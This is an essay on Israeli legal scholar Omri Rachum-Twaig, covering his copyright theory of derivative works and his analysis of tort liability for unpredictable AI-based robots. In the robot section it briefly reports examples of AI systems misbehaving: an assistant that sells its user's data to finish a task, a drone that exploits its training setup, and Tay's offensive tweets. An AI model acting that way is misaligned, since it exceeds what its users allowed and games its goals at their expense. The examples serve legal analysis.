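# Omri Rachum-Twaig: Israeli scholar of copyright and of liability for AI

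## Education, career and fields of law

Omri Rachum-Twaig is an Israeli lawyer and legal scholar. He is a partner at the law firm Fischer (FBC) and an adjunct professor (a teacher outside the permanent staff) at Tel Aviv University's law faculty. Other scholars read him mainly for his book *Copyright Law and Derivative Works* (2019) and for a 2020 article in the University of Illinois Law Review. The article gives his answer to who should pay when an AI-based robot causes harm, a question that lawyers in many countries now debate. By "AI-based robot" he means software agents as well as machines with bodies, so long as humans inherently cannot foresee or cannot explain what the program does.

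### From music to a doctorate in copyright

He came to law from music. Between 2005 and 2009 he took a music degree at Tel Aviv University and worked as a percussionist, in orchestras and in a duo. In the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Interview with Omri Rachum-Twaig*, he said that moving from performing to law "naturally pushed me towards legal fields such as intellectual property", and that intellectual property led him to the law of information and technology. He did not explain the link further, but it is probably that musicians often borrow from earlier music. His doctorate was about how much of that kind of borrowing the law should allow.

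The dates of Rachum-Twaig's training come mostly from his Tel Aviv University profile page, *Omri Rachum-Twaig*. He studied there for the LL.B., the first degree in law, from 2009 to 2013 and graduated magna cum laude. He also edited a volume of the university's law review and worked as a research assistant to five of the faculty's teachers, mostly on contract, environmental law and civil procedure, but on tort and property for Avihay Dorfman. In the last year of his degree, he worked as a student at the firm where he is now a partner. He then clerked for Justice Yoram Danziger of the Supreme Court of Israel for a year, from 2013 to 2014.

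Rachum-Twaig went straight from his clerkship into doctoral work. Tel Aviv University's Hebrew page *ד"ר עמרי רחום טוויג* places him on the faculty's direct track to a PhD, and his biographies mention no master's degree in between. His supervisor was Michael Birnhack, a professor who has written books on copyright and privacy. Birnhack's CV, Tel Aviv University's *Michael Dan Birnhack* (2022), lists Rachum-Twaig as a doctoral student from 2014 to 2017, with a thesis titled "Derivative Rights". The thesis became the basis for Rachum-Twaig's book on copyright, and his other book is on privacy, Birnhack's other subject.

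His early publications range more widely than that. The list in FBC's biography *Omri Rachum-Twaig, Dr.* includes two pieces with Justice Danziger on the duties of company directors, one on the drafting of Israel's Clean Air Act, and one on whether copyright protects gourmet dishes. One recurring interest is remedies, or what a court should order once it has found that someone's right was violated. An example is a Hebrew article on discrimination, Nimrod Abramov and Rachum-Twaig's *Specific Performance in the Absence of an Enforceable Contract and the Consent Prism* (2015). Israeli anti-discrimination statutes provide a range of remedies but don't specify what a victim must show to get each one. The article is about whether every remedy should be available for every violation, whatever the circumstances. Specific performance, the remedy in the title, is a court order to carry out a contract,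 which makes it awkward to apply when a business turned the victim away before there was any contract.

He returned to remedies in a 2017 article on liability rules, which let a person override someone else's right by paying compensation, and again in a paper with the legal scholar Ohad Somech on unauthorised access to computers. His copyright book also ends with a proposal about remedies, and a good part of his copyright theory concerns what an owner may demand as well as what the owner owns.

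### Which posts he holds now

Rachum-Twaig's current posts take some care to identify because old biographies are still online. Tel Aviv University's English profile still describes him as a doctoral candidate, and its CV stops in 2014. The Hebrew profile has an updated heading that lists him as "Dr." and an external teacher, but the text below it is still his old student biography.

According to his most recent biography, from his firm FBC, Rachum-Twaig is a partner in the corporate department, where he works on intellectual property, information technology and cyber matters. The biography also lists him as an adjunct professor at Tel Aviv University, where he teaches cyber and information technology law to undergraduates and master's students, and as a senior fellow at the university's Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. The center's page *Dr. Omri Rahum - Twig* lists the same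 three positions.

His research fellowship at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has probably ended, possibly well before 2025. He gave his interview on robots and liability there, and the centre's page, the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Omri Rachum-Twaig*, lists two of his research projects in that area, one on how to regulate robot behaviour and one on products liability for connected devices. Chambers' *Omri Rachum-Twaig* (2024), an entry in a directory of lawyers, and the IBA's *Speaker details*, for an International Bar Association conference in February 2025, include the fellowship, but FBC's newer text does not. The two texts that include it omit his 2023 privacy book, which suggests that he or the firm wrote them earlier and reused them.

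Rachum-Twaig has taught commercial cyber law in the executive master's programme in law that Tel Aviv University and Berkeley run jointly. This teaching is his only link to Berkeley in these biographies, none of which lists a stay there as a visiting researcher.

Rachum-Twaig was also a co-researcher on a project on artificial intelligence and the society of the future, which received a grant of 150,000 euros from the Volkswagen Foundation in 2020, according to Netanya Academic College's CV of Ohad Somech, *ד"ר אוהד סומך*.

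### The Supreme Court citation

Several of the biographies also say that the Supreme Court of Israel has cited his work, but none names a case. FBC says this of his articles "in various legal fields and mainly law and technology", so most readers would think of copyright or AI.

The Israeli Supreme Court has cited his work on company law at least once, in *Civil Appeal 4024/13 Tikva*, a judgment of 29 August 2016 by Justices Amit, Zilbertal and Mazuz. The directors of a company that ran a vocational training village had moved very large sums to a subsidiary. In their defence they relied on the business judgment rule, under which a court does not second-guess the content of a business decision, even a mistaken one, if the directors followed a proper process in making it. The court examined the directors' process and concluded that most of them had breached their duty of care. It left open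 whether, and in what form, Israeli law had adopted the rule. At that point in the judgment, it referred readers to a 2015 book chapter by Danziger and "Rahum-Twig" (English spellings of his name vary) and to an article by another scholar, Amir Licht.

The statement in the biographies is therefore correct, but the court cited the chapter only as part of a debate that case law had not settled, and did not base its decision on it. The biographies are the only source for any citation of his work on copyright or AI.

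### Practice, scholarship and the privacy book

In the Federmann interview, Rachum-Twaig said that he wanted to combine practice with academic work, and that cyber law, privacy and intellectual property "always require both a practical and academic perspective". He did not argue the point at length, but another of his answers suggests a reason for it. Asked whether the cyber age raises harder questions than earlier times did, he said not necessarily, because every large social change, such as the industrial revolution, has sent lawyers back to the basics of tort law. He added that lawyers must now go back more often, and that each time they need more technical knowledge and more help from other disciplines. If he is right, scholars will fall behind unless they see the technology in use, and practitioners will keep applying doctrines that no longer fit unless they step back to reexamine them.

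His own career follows the prescription fairly closely. Besides his law degrees, he holds the CISSP, an information security certificate that engineers and security managers usually take. He advises clients on data protection, security, technology deals, AI and the export of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Chambers put him in Band 2 for information technology and data protection in its 2024 global guide. He and his colleague Amit Dat wrote the Israeli chapters of *Data Protection & Privacy 2023*, a handbook for practising lawyers.

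As a lawyer who advises companies on AI, Rachum-Twaig knows what they can realistically do to monitor a system or switch it off. But the rules he proposes would apply to companies of the same kind, so it is worth checking whether they ask too little of the firms that build and run such systems, though this is no reason to discount his proposals.

The clearest product of the combination is *Privacy and Data Protection in Law Israel* (the catalogue gives the title in this word order), a 174-page book he wrote with Birnhack, published in 2023. The publisher, Kluwer, derived it from a multi-volume encyclopaedia of national laws and presents it as a practical guide. The book covers privacy as a constitutional right, the relevant international conventions, privacy in electronic communications and at work, and the rules for handling personal data.

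Privacy law in Israel rests on a Basic Law of 1992, which has constitutional standing, and on the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Israel*, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, approved a thirteenth amendment to the 1981 law in August 2024, with effect from August 2025. The first edition of the book came out before that change, so it is not enough on its own for a reader who needs the current law. A second edition is titled *Privacy and Data Protection Law in Israel*.

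### The law behind his work

Copyright gives the maker of a work control over certain uses of it for a limited time. In Israel it is governed by the Knesset's *Copyright Act, 2007*, which replaced a British act of 1911. According to a guide from law.co.il (2020), the Act covers literary, artistic, dramatic and musical works, and sound recordings. A creation is protected only if it fits one of these categories and has been fixed in some lasting form. Copyright covers the way an idea is expressed but not the idea itself, so a novelist can prevent others from printing her detective story but not from writing their own.

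The reproduction right is the right to control copying of the work itself. Someone who photocopies a novel and sells the copies infringes it. Turning the novel into a film is different, because the film adds a great deal that was not in the book, such as actors, images, music and a new structure. Lawyers call the film a derivative work, meaning a new work built on an earlier one, and in many countries it also requires the novelist's permission. In practice the two acts overlap, since films often copy dialogue and scenes from the book.

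Tort law determines when someone must compensate another person for harm outside a contract. Its most familiar branch is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist is negligent because a careful driver would have watched the road and because the collision was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have anticipated that type of harm.

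Strict liability applies regardless of how much care a person took. In many legal systems, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog was on a lead and had never bitten anyone before. The line between strict liability and negligence is not always clear. In a Hebrew article on the limits of liability in negligence, the tort scholar Israel Gilead criticised the majority judges in one Israeli case for departing from the basic principles of negligence, and warned that their approach threatened to blur that line.

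Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. If a kettle has faulty wiring and gives its owner a shock, she can claim against the manufacturer even though she bought it from a shop and has no contract with the manufacturer. In many legal systems she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the kettle was defective and that the defect injured her. She would have no claim if she scalded herself by knocking over a sound kettle.

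## Copyright and works based on earlier works

Rachum-Twaig's copyright scholarship is about the copyright owner's right to control derivative works, mostly under US law. Congress gave the right its present form in the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act defines derivative works to include translations, musical arrangements, film versions and any other form in which someone might recast or adapt a work, so the author of a sequel usually needs permission, just as a film-maker does.

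Rachum-Twaig argues that the law should separate the derivative works right from the reproduction right, and give owners weaker remedies against people who make derivative works than against people who merely copy. He reasons that the purpose of copyright is to promote creativity, and that people who create build on the expressions in earlier works as well as on the ideas. In his view, making a derivative work is therefore creative in a way that copying is not.

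At present the two rights overlap almost completely. Melville Nimmer, who wrote a leading treatise on US copyright, called the derivative works right "superfluous" for that reason. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson thinks the right could stand on its own.

Rachum-Twaig based *Recreating Copyright* (2017) on a chapter of his doctorate, and its author note lists him as a visiting researcher at Berkeley's law school. The article compares three books that someone might base on J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The first is a new novel about a sixteen-year-old who runs away to the big city and learns about adult life. It takes only Salinger's idea, which copyright does not protect. The second is a sequel about the relationship between an older "Mr. C." and the 90-year-old author who invented him. The third is Salinger's text word for word, with Holden Caulfield renamed James Sheffield.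 Courts would probably treat both the sequel and the renamed copy as infringements. Rachum-Twaig groups the sequel with the new novel because, on his reading of the psychology, both authors made something new.

The sequel exists, and Salinger sued over it. Rachum-Twaig cites the appeal, *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), as a ruling that the sequel infringed. But the court agreed only that Salinger would probably win, and it set aside the preliminary injunction because the trial judge had presumed that he would suffer irreparable harm. US judges therefore already had some room to let a derivative work go ahead and leave the owner to claim money.

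### The psychology of creating

*Recreating Copyright* covers theories of creativity from 1926 onwards, and Rachum-Twaig finds the same two stages in all of them. In the first, the author thinks without focus, making loose associations and forming vague ideas. In the second, she turns an idea into a definite work, mainly by using what she already knows about the field. In his example, a painter painting a field of sunflowers draws on technique, on how sunflowers look in nature, and on other people's pictures of sunflowers. Those pictures are expression in the copyright sense, and she may well use them in the same way as the rest of her knowledge.

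Rachum-Twaig thinks the unfocused first stage also matters, because it supplies something that is the author's own. Many scholars have attacked the "romantic author", the lone genius who makes a work out of nothing, as a myth that distorts copyright. He agrees that nobody creates from nothing, but he thinks the law is right to require originality.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked 37 people to draw an animal from another planet. The vast majority drew creatures with earthly features such as symmetrical bodies, limbs and sense organs. Ward then asked 180 people to draw an animal from a planet completely unlike Earth, and told some of them that it had feathers, had fur or lived underwater. Those told it had feathers tended to draw wings and beaks, and those told it lived underwater tended to draw fins. Ward and his colleagues attributed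 this to a "path of least resistance", in which people start from an example they know and alter it.

Michele Mobley and colleagues had 160 people combine categories into new ones, invent members for them and write a story. More distant categories led to more original but lower-quality results. In a much smaller study, the psychologists Sawako Yokochi and Takeshi Okada followed one traditional Chinese ink painter for three years. He made eight paintings on a blank surface and eight on a surface where two other people had drawn fifteen random lines. He used the same strategy every time on the blank surface, but with the lines his compositions were less accurate and his style was much more original.

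These experiments are good evidence that people start from what they know, but weaker evidence that they use protected expression, which the legal argument depends on. Nobody owns the idea of wings or fins, and a person who draws an alien with a beak has not copied anyone's drawing. Rachum-Twaig connects knowledge to expression largely by interpretation. When the psychologists write about stored memories, he argues that these "more than likely" contain expressions as well as ideas. That is plausible, but the experimenters did not set out to test it.

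His historical evidence fits the claim better. The psychologist Robert Weisberg found that Mozart's first four piano concertos contain no original music, because Mozart adapted them from five other composers. Three more, from 1772, are works by Johann Christian Bach that Mozart rearranged and orchestrated. Weisberg also traced figures in Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to paintings by Cézanne, Goya and Manet. Mozart clearly took expression, but it is less clear that Picasso did, since a court might well call a pose or a general composition an idea.

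### Would a ban make authors more original?

Joseph Fishman, who also studies intellectual property and creativity, used some of the same research to defend copyright. In a 2015 article in the Harvard Law Review, he argued that the law's constraints push authors to be more creative. If people tend to choose the easiest option, a rule against it may force them to find something new.

Some of Rachum-Twaig's own evidence supports this. Mobley's participants were more original when the task took them further from familiar combinations. His best answer is that a work's value doesn't depend on originality alone. Mobley's distant combinations were also worse, and Ward and the language researcher Yuliya Kolomyts concluded that people who start from more abstract ideas tend to produce newer but less usable things. An author who must avoid everything familiar may therefore write something original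 that nobody wants to read.

The constraint that made the ink painter more original was having to work with other people's lines. Copyright does the opposite by keeping authors from using other people's material, so his case supports Fishman less than it might seem to. None of these three experiments tested a legal ban, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### From facts about creativity to a legal rule

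In *Recreating Copyright*, Rachum-Twaig mostly accepts the objection that, even if the psychology is right, it is not obvious why the law should follow it. Psychologists describe how people think, which does not tell lawmakers what to aim for. He wants psychology to play the same part in copyright as it does in behavioural economics, where findings about irrational choices changed economists' predictions but not their goal of maximising welfare.

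Rachum-Twaig therefore claims only that the law cannot justify treating derivative works differently on the ground that they are less creative. He does not argue that every work is derivative or that no other justification is possible, and he calls a shift to a new copyright regime premature. The evidence is strong enough to support this limited claim.

In a companion article about genre, he argues more boldly that if copyright is meant to enrich the creative world, and genre theorists can explain what enriches it, lawmakers should close any gap between the law and genre theory. This will persuade people who share that view of copyright's purpose, but those who think copyright exists to reward an author's labour (Locke's theory) or to protect a work as part of the author's personality (Hegel's) need a different argument. Rachum-Twaig discusses both theories in the third chapter of his book.

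### Poe, Doyle and the detective story

A genre here is a set of conventions that affect how people make and understand texts. In *A Genre Theory of Copyright*, Rachum-Twaig (2016) calls these conventions common building blocks. They give authors material to work with and rules to bend, and they help audiences understand a new work by comparing it with works they know.

His case study is the detective story, which Edgar Allan Poe is usually said to have invented with *The Murders in the Rue Morgue* in 1841. Arthur Conan Doyle published the first Sherlock Holmes book in 1887. Rachum-Twaig sorts what Doyle shared with Poe by how abstract it is:

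- Both writers made a detective the hero, which was new when Poe did it.
- Both gave him a companion who needs everything explained, and so the reader gets the explanation too.
- Poe's Dupin and Doyle's Holmes share many traits. Each is a loner who smokes a pipe, walks the city at night and solves by deduction what the police cannot.
- They also share a scene. In Poe's story two women die in a fourth-floor apartment locked from the inside, and the killer turns out to be an orangutan from Borneo, brought by a sailor, that climbed in through a window. In Doyle's *The Sign of Four* a man dies in a locked room on the third floor, and the killer is a small man from the Andaman Islands, brought by a former soldier, who climbed in through the roof.

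Doyle also expected some readers to know Poe. Watson tells Holmes that he is like Dupin, and Holmes replies that Dupin was "a very inferior fellow". The remark is funny only to readers who know who Dupin is. Even if Doyle had not named Dupin, readers of Poe would know roughly what to expect from a brilliant recluse with a slower friend. This part of the argument gives the public an interest in borrowing that is separate from the author's convenience, which the psychology could not do.

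Rachum-Twaig thinks that under modern law Doyle would probably have infringed Poe's copyright. The dates allow this, since under today's US term of the author's life plus seventy years, Poe's rights would have lasted until the end of 1919. It is less certain that a court would find infringement, because a detective hero, a puzzled friend and perhaps even a locked room could all count as ideas, which Doyle would have been free to use. The detective story also kept growing through the twentieth century, when copyright was much stronger than in Poe's day. The example therefore shows that a genre can owe a lot to borrowing, but leaves open how much of it modern copyright would stop.

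### Which copyright rules fit

Rachum-Twaig finds that several doctrines already allow authors to use building blocks. The idea/expression distinction frees the most abstract ones. The doctrine of *scènes à faire*, or stock scenes, frees expressions that a genre requires, such as the shooting duel in a Western. Fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses of protected work, covers many parodies and other uses that give the original a new meaning or purpose.

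Fair use depends on a four-factor test that many sequels and adaptations fail. A court can recognise a stock scene only after many authors have used it. The locked-room murder was not yet standard when Doyle wrote his, and it became standard because writers like him reused it. Rachum-Twaig therefore thinks the stock-scene doctrine protects a mature genre but does little for a new one.

One exception is a 2003 case in which CBS, which owned the show *Survivor*, asked a federal court in New York to stop ABC from broadcasting *I'm a Celebrity: Get Me Out of Here!* Contestants on both shows had to eat worms. The court treated worm-eating as a stock scene for a show set somewhere remote and hostile, although it had no proof that survival shows had become a genre with that convention. Rachum-Twaig regards the decision as unusual.

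The derivative works right is the doctrine Rachum-Twaig finds inconsistent with genre theory. It lets the first author stop others from using the concrete building blocks that the other doctrines don't leave free to use. He does not want to abolish it, though, and accepts that the first author sometimes has a real interest in later works.

### Three conditions for a derivative work

The full proposal is in his book *Copyright Law and Derivative Works*, which came out in November 2018 with a 2019 date. Rachum-Twaig would replace the open-ended US definition with three conditions, all of which a derivative work must meet:

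1. It adds a substantial original contribution to the work it reuses.
2. The expression it takes is an inseparable part of the new work.
3. No existing unprotected expression could replace what it takes without undermining the new work's purpose. He calls this non-fungibility.

The statute would list examples alongside the definition, including translations, sequels and prequels, abridgments, improvements, and works that take an earlier work apart and rebuild it. Courts could add others.

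Two invented cases illustrate the difference. Suppose a novelist writes a sequel about the later life of a famous detective who is still in copyright. She adds a new plot, the detective appears on every page, and no public-domain character could replace him because the book is about his life. The sequel meets all three conditions. Suppose instead that a director uses a recent pop song in the background of a bar scene. The director adds plenty of original work, but the song could be removed without harming the film, and an old recording that is out of copyright would work just as well. The film fails the second and third conditions, so the director needs an ordinary licence, which the song's owner can refuse.

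The result depends largely on how a judge describes the new work's purpose. If the sequel is meant to tell a good detective story, Dupin is free to use and would serve, but if it is meant to continue one particular detective's life, only that detective will do. Doyle could probably have given Holmes a different puzzle, so a court might find Poe's locked room replaceable and refuse to call *The Sign of Four* a derivative work. If the scene were protected, Doyle would then be worse off under the new definition than a writer who took Dupin outright. Genre conventions can often be replaced one at a time, so the non-fungibility condition fits rather badly with the example Rachum-Twaig uses to argue for reform.

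Other scholars would narrow the derivative works right in different ways. Oren Bracha would limit it to versions of a whole work in a different medium, so it would cover a film of a novel but not a sequel. Copyright owners also use the right against generative AI systems, even when the output is not substantially similar to their works. In *Generating Derivatives*, Bracha (2024) argues that courts should reject those claims.

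The book seems to have been well received. The *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice* published a two-page review with a favourable title, *A reasoned and reasonable argument to untangle the derivative works right* (2019).

### A right to payment in place of a veto

In the last chapter of the book, Rachum-Twaig proposes a compulsory licence, because a new definition would not help someone writing a sequel much if the copyright owner could still forbid it. Anyone could make and distribute a work that meets the three conditions, but would owe the first author an appropriate royalty. Other doctrines would still apply, so someone whose parody is fair use would presumably still owe nothing.

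His proposed licence is modelled on the one for cover songs. In the United States, once a song has been released on a recording, other musicians can record their own versions for a set fee without asking permission. They cannot change the song's basic melody or character, so that licence is narrower than the one he proposes. A licence for derivative works would have to cover far more varied borrowing. A translator uses a whole novel, while a sequel writer may use one character, and it is hard to see how a single rate could be fair for both.

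For the owner, the change is from a property rule to a liability rule, a distinction Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in a 1972 article. Under a property rule, someone who wants your house has to persuade you to sell. Under a liability rule, the government can take a strip of your garden for a road if it pays you. Salinger's power to block sequels was closer to a property rule. Under the compulsory licence, he could have disputed the payment but not stopped the sequel.

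Liability rules are easy to defend on economic grounds, for example where bargaining is slow or an owner holds out. They are harder to reconcile with corrective justice, the theory that private law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. If the law lets me take your property as long as I pay, it seems that I have done no wrong, so the payment has nothing to correct. If I have done wrong, the law should not let me do it for a price.

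In *The Right-Based View of the Cathedral*, Rachum-Twaig and Somech (2016) try to remove this conflict by analysing three existing examples of pure liability rules under a new model, which they believe is consistent with corrective justice. The book has its own corrective-justice model for derivative works. This matters for the licence because an author who loses her veto will ask why she should give up a right so that the public can have more sequels. If the licence is defended only by its public benefit, the answer has to be that her right gives way. If liability rules fit corrective justice, a defender can answer instead that her right only ever entitled her to payment.

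### The owner's incentive

The most practical objection is an economic one, that novelists have more reason to write if they can sell the film rights, and fewer novels may be worth writing if anyone may adapt them. In the genre article, Rachum-Twaig replies that the existence of an economic theory does not make other theories invalid. He adds that genre theory and economics agree about much of copyright, and that economists disagree about derivative works. William Landes and Richard Posner, who support economic analysis of law, called the case for the right to control them "a subtle one". His main reply is that the economic argument depends on figures nobody has, such as how many works would exist without the right and how many the right prevents.

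The lack of data is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the right does more good than harm, or sure that it doesn't. Rachum-Twaig does cite one set of experiments, in which Stefan Bechtold, Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman found that people decided whether to borrow or start from scratch according to how hard they believed innovation would be, and that copyright's incentives made no difference. This is a reason to doubt that authors respond to incentives as neatly as the economic models assume. It is weaker evidence about film studios and publishers, which employ people to weigh those incentives.

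The compulsory licence answers part of the objection, because the novelist would still be paid, but she could not sell exclusive rights. A studio that spends $100 million on a film wants to know that no rival will release another version the same summer. The novelist could no longer promise that, so the studio would probably offer her less or make a different film. A period of exclusive rights before the licence begins would reduce this problem, though sequel writers would have to wait.

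## Why he thinks tort law does not fit AI-based robots

Rachum-Twaig was probably already researching robots when his copyright book came out in late 2018. The Federmann Center, Israel's National Cyber Directorate and a 2017–2018 seed fund of the University of Geneva and the Hebrew University supported the research. He gave an example from it in his interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center, where he also spoke of lawyers going back to the basics of tort law. In the example, a smart personal assistant sells its user's personal data because that is the most efficient way to finish an everyday task, although neither the user nor the designer told it to.

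He had also recently worked with Ohad Somech on a basic question of property law. *Breaking into an Empty House* (2019) is about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute that lets the owner of a computer sue people who access it without permission. The difficult cases involve information that nobody owns. The company hiQ, for instance, collected data from public profiles on LinkedIn. If a court makes hiQ stop or hand over its profits, LinkedIn in effect gains a property right in the profiles that no other law gives it, but if the court does nothing, the ban on unauthorised access means little.

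Their solution depends on whether the owner had opened the information to the public. If so, a company like hiQ could ask a court for access in return for a fee, much as someone with a landlocked field can get a right of way over a neighbour's land. If the information was private, or the company went in without asking the court first, the owner could get an injunction and recover its enforcement costs, but not the profits. He also prefers payment to a veto in his copyright work.

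A footnote in the robot article links it to copyright more directly. Psychologists who study creativity distinguish routine problems from ill-defined ones, which leave room for creative work, and Rachum-Twaig had used the distinction in his book. In the footnote he suggests that a machine-learning program with an ill-defined goal will be highly unpredictable and perhaps creative. But his argument about robots does not depend on his copyright theory.

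### What counts as an AI-based robot

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) builds his definition of "robot" on one by two American scholars, Lemley and Casey. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), they use the word for any hardware or software that behaves intelligently, with or without a body. Rachum-Twaig asks whether anyone is liable for harm done by a robot, a question that comes before theirs of what a court should order.

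He narrows their definition to robots whose acts humans inherently cannot foresee or cannot explain. In older AI, programmers wrote the rules, so they could trace any decision back to an instruction. In machine learning, designers set a goal and the program learns how to reach it by trial and error. Lemley and Casey describe engineers training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that the best way to reach the centre from near the edge was to leave the circle.

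Rachum-Twaig accepts that predictability is a matter of degree. A robot with a precise goal in simple surroundings will be fairly predictable, and one with a vague goal among many people and machines will not. He therefore treats self-driving cars separately, although most of the legal literature is about them. They have specific goals and operate under strict physical and legal rules, so people can predict much of what they do, or at least explain it afterwards. He thinks this may be why he reaches different conclusions from scholars who start with cars.

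Part of his conclusion is therefore true by definition. If nobody can foresee what a robot will do, rules that depend on foresight will fit it badly. The importance of this conclusion depends on how many real systems belong in the class, and he offers little evidence about that. He admits that the definition may describe only part of the technology of his day, and says that existing law should go on governing harm that does not raise the difficulties he describes.

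He opens with two chatbots, though neither is a clear case of unforeseeable harm. Microsoft shut down Tay in March 2016 after it posted racist and misogynistic tweets. Lemley and Casey class this as misuse, because hundreds of Twitter users had deliberately fed Tay such remarks, but they mention that one might call the failure to plan for that a design defect. Facebook ended an experiment in which two bargaining bots had drifted into exchanges that its developers could not understand, but those bots hurt nobody.

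### New harms, no legal person and no foresight

Rachum-Twaig describes three difficulties of unequal importance. In a shorter summary of the argument, *Liability for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Robots* names the lack of a legal person behind the act and the lack of foreseeability as the two key factors.

The remaining difficulty is that robots may cause harms that tort law covers poorly. US courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which a robot that handles money could easily cause. He also imagines a home-safety robot that decides who may enter a house, mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks her in. She is uninjured and nothing is broken, but she temporarily loses her freedom. Tort law already recognizes this harm as false imprisonment, but that tort normally requires a person who meant to confine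 someone, and here no person did.

Rachum-Twaig sees a problem of agency. Courts impose liability on people and companies, not on robots, so the victim has to find a human or a company behind the robot. The natural model is the employer, who pays for the wrongs that employees commit at work. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone has that kind of control over a robot whose acts they cannot predict. He accepts that a restaurant with a robot waiter might well be liable for harm to its customers, but he expects many cases in which no human is in a position like the restaurant's.

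The doubt seems overstated. Employers cannot predict everything their staff will do either, and a restaurant still pays when a waiter spills hot soup on someone. A firm that can retrain a robot or switch it off has something close to a right of control. Lior (2020) also explores the analogy with employers in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. The analogy is weaker for a robot that its maker has sold and that nobody supervises.

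Rachum-Twaig's argument centres on foreseeability, which tort law generally requires. Designers could add fixed rules, such as a ban on killing, but he argues that adding enough rules to make all of a robot's acts foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

Rachum-Twaig agrees with the objection that the law requires people to foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it comes about. For example, a self-driving car may run a red light for reasons nobody can explain, but anyone can foresee that a car might do so and hit someone. The objection matters for his definition because it includes robots whose acts are merely unexplainable, and these can still do foreseeable harm.

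He replies that robots at their technological peak may be able to cause almost any type of harm. Courts could then find many types of harm unforeseeable, which would leave the victims without a claim. Or they could treat all harm as foreseeable, but then foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and people would have to pay for harm they could not have avoided.

The reply is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant than for a robot with one job. A company that gives a robot control of the door locks can surely foresee that it will lock the wrong person in. Rachum-Twaig himself foresaw this, and he also foresaw an assistant selling its user's data. In his examples, the hard part is foreseeing when and why the harm will happen.

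His claim that foreseeability is partly a normative question is more convincing. A judge can describe the same event in different ways, and the technology does not determine which description is right. If an AI personal assistant sells someone's medical records while booking a holiday, the judge can call that a breach of privacy, which is easy to foresee, or describe it in full detail, which makes it not easy to foresee.

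### How the existing doctrines fare

Rachum-Twaig then goes through the main doctrines of US tort law as they stood in 2020. Products liability looks the most promising, since companies make and sell many robots like any other product. It covers three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defects**, where a unit departs from its specification. A robot that leaves the factory with a broken sensor is an ordinary case, and he sees no special problem with it.
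- **Design defects**, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Some courts ask whether the product is more dangerous than consumers would expect.
- **Inadequate instructions or warnings**, where better ones would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

Rachum-Twaig sees a problem when a robot works as its makers intended and still does harm. A claim about design or warnings depends on foreseeable risk, but buyers want AI-based robots to do things that nobody specified. He points out that if a court declared the risks of AI always foreseeable, a manufacturer could argue that buyers could foresee them too, and a court might say that the buyers had accepted them.

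Many robots are also provided as services. If a spa uses robot masseurs, its clients buy a massage, and products liability does not apply to the spa because it neither makes nor sells the robots. The same is true of an online service whose bot chooses the music for a party. This gap is real, but it would exist even if the programs were completely predictable.

People who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, are liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The Restatement of Torts lists six factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Rachum-Twaig thinks that one clearly fits AI-based robots: reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Another, that the activity does not suit the place, might fit in special cases, such as a medical robot that treats a patient without human supervision. He thinks the other four do not fit,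 because he expects robots to be common and valuable, and to cause less frequent and no more serious harm than products that humans operate.

That leaves negligence, the default rule. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. He expects courts to find a duty fairly easily. Breach is harder, because US courts commonly test it with the Hand formula, from a judgment of 1947. A person is careless if she omits a precaution whose cost (B) is lower than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L):

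B < P × L

Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and would prevent a harm of $1,000,000. Omitting it is careless only if the probability of the harm exceeds 1%, because 1% of $1,000,000 is $10,000. At 2%, the expected harm is $20,000 and the firm should have taken the precaution, but at 0.5% it is only $5,000 and the firm was entitled not to. The court cannot decide the case if it cannot tell which probability is right. Rachum-Twaig adds that with an AI-based robot, the court may not know the size of the harm either, or whether any precaution short of abandoning the robot would have worked.

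This is a good account of the problem, but it shows that the formula fails mainly when the precaution is expensive. If the precaution in the example cost $100, the threshold would be 0.01%, and a court might be confident that the risk was higher than that without knowing by how much.

Rachum-Twaig's treatment of dangerous activities is also hard to reconcile with his treatment of negligence. If he can say that robots will probably do less harm than machines that humans operate, then somebody has at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

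Foreseeability is also a problem for causation. Even if a firm was careless, a court may decide that the robot's unexpected act broke the link between the carelessness and the injury.

### Why not make someone pay regardless of fault?

Rachum-Twaig rejects strict liability as a general regime on economic grounds, even though it would remove the difficulty of proving fault. He relies on a test by Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, which places liability on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, such as the manufacturer of a kettle.

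The hospital that runs an AI-based medical robot probably knows more about its risks than the patient does, but parents who leave a general-purpose assistant to watch their children may know more than its designer. Rachum-Twaig thinks that often everyone involved will know equally little about the risks.

He supports this by citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed that strict liability is the better rule when injurers understand the risk and victims do not. Rachum-Twaig infers that strict liability is inefficient, or at least no better than the alternatives, when both sides are equally ignorant. The weaker claim, that it is no better, is easier to accept but is not a reason to prefer another rule.

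In a 1992 article, Shavell argued that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to find out about risks, because a firm that must pay for every accident gains by learning how to prevent them. Rachum-Twaig replies that for AI-based robots this information may be technologically impossible to get. Strict liability would then not improve foresight, and designers who could not estimate their costs might build too many or too few robots.

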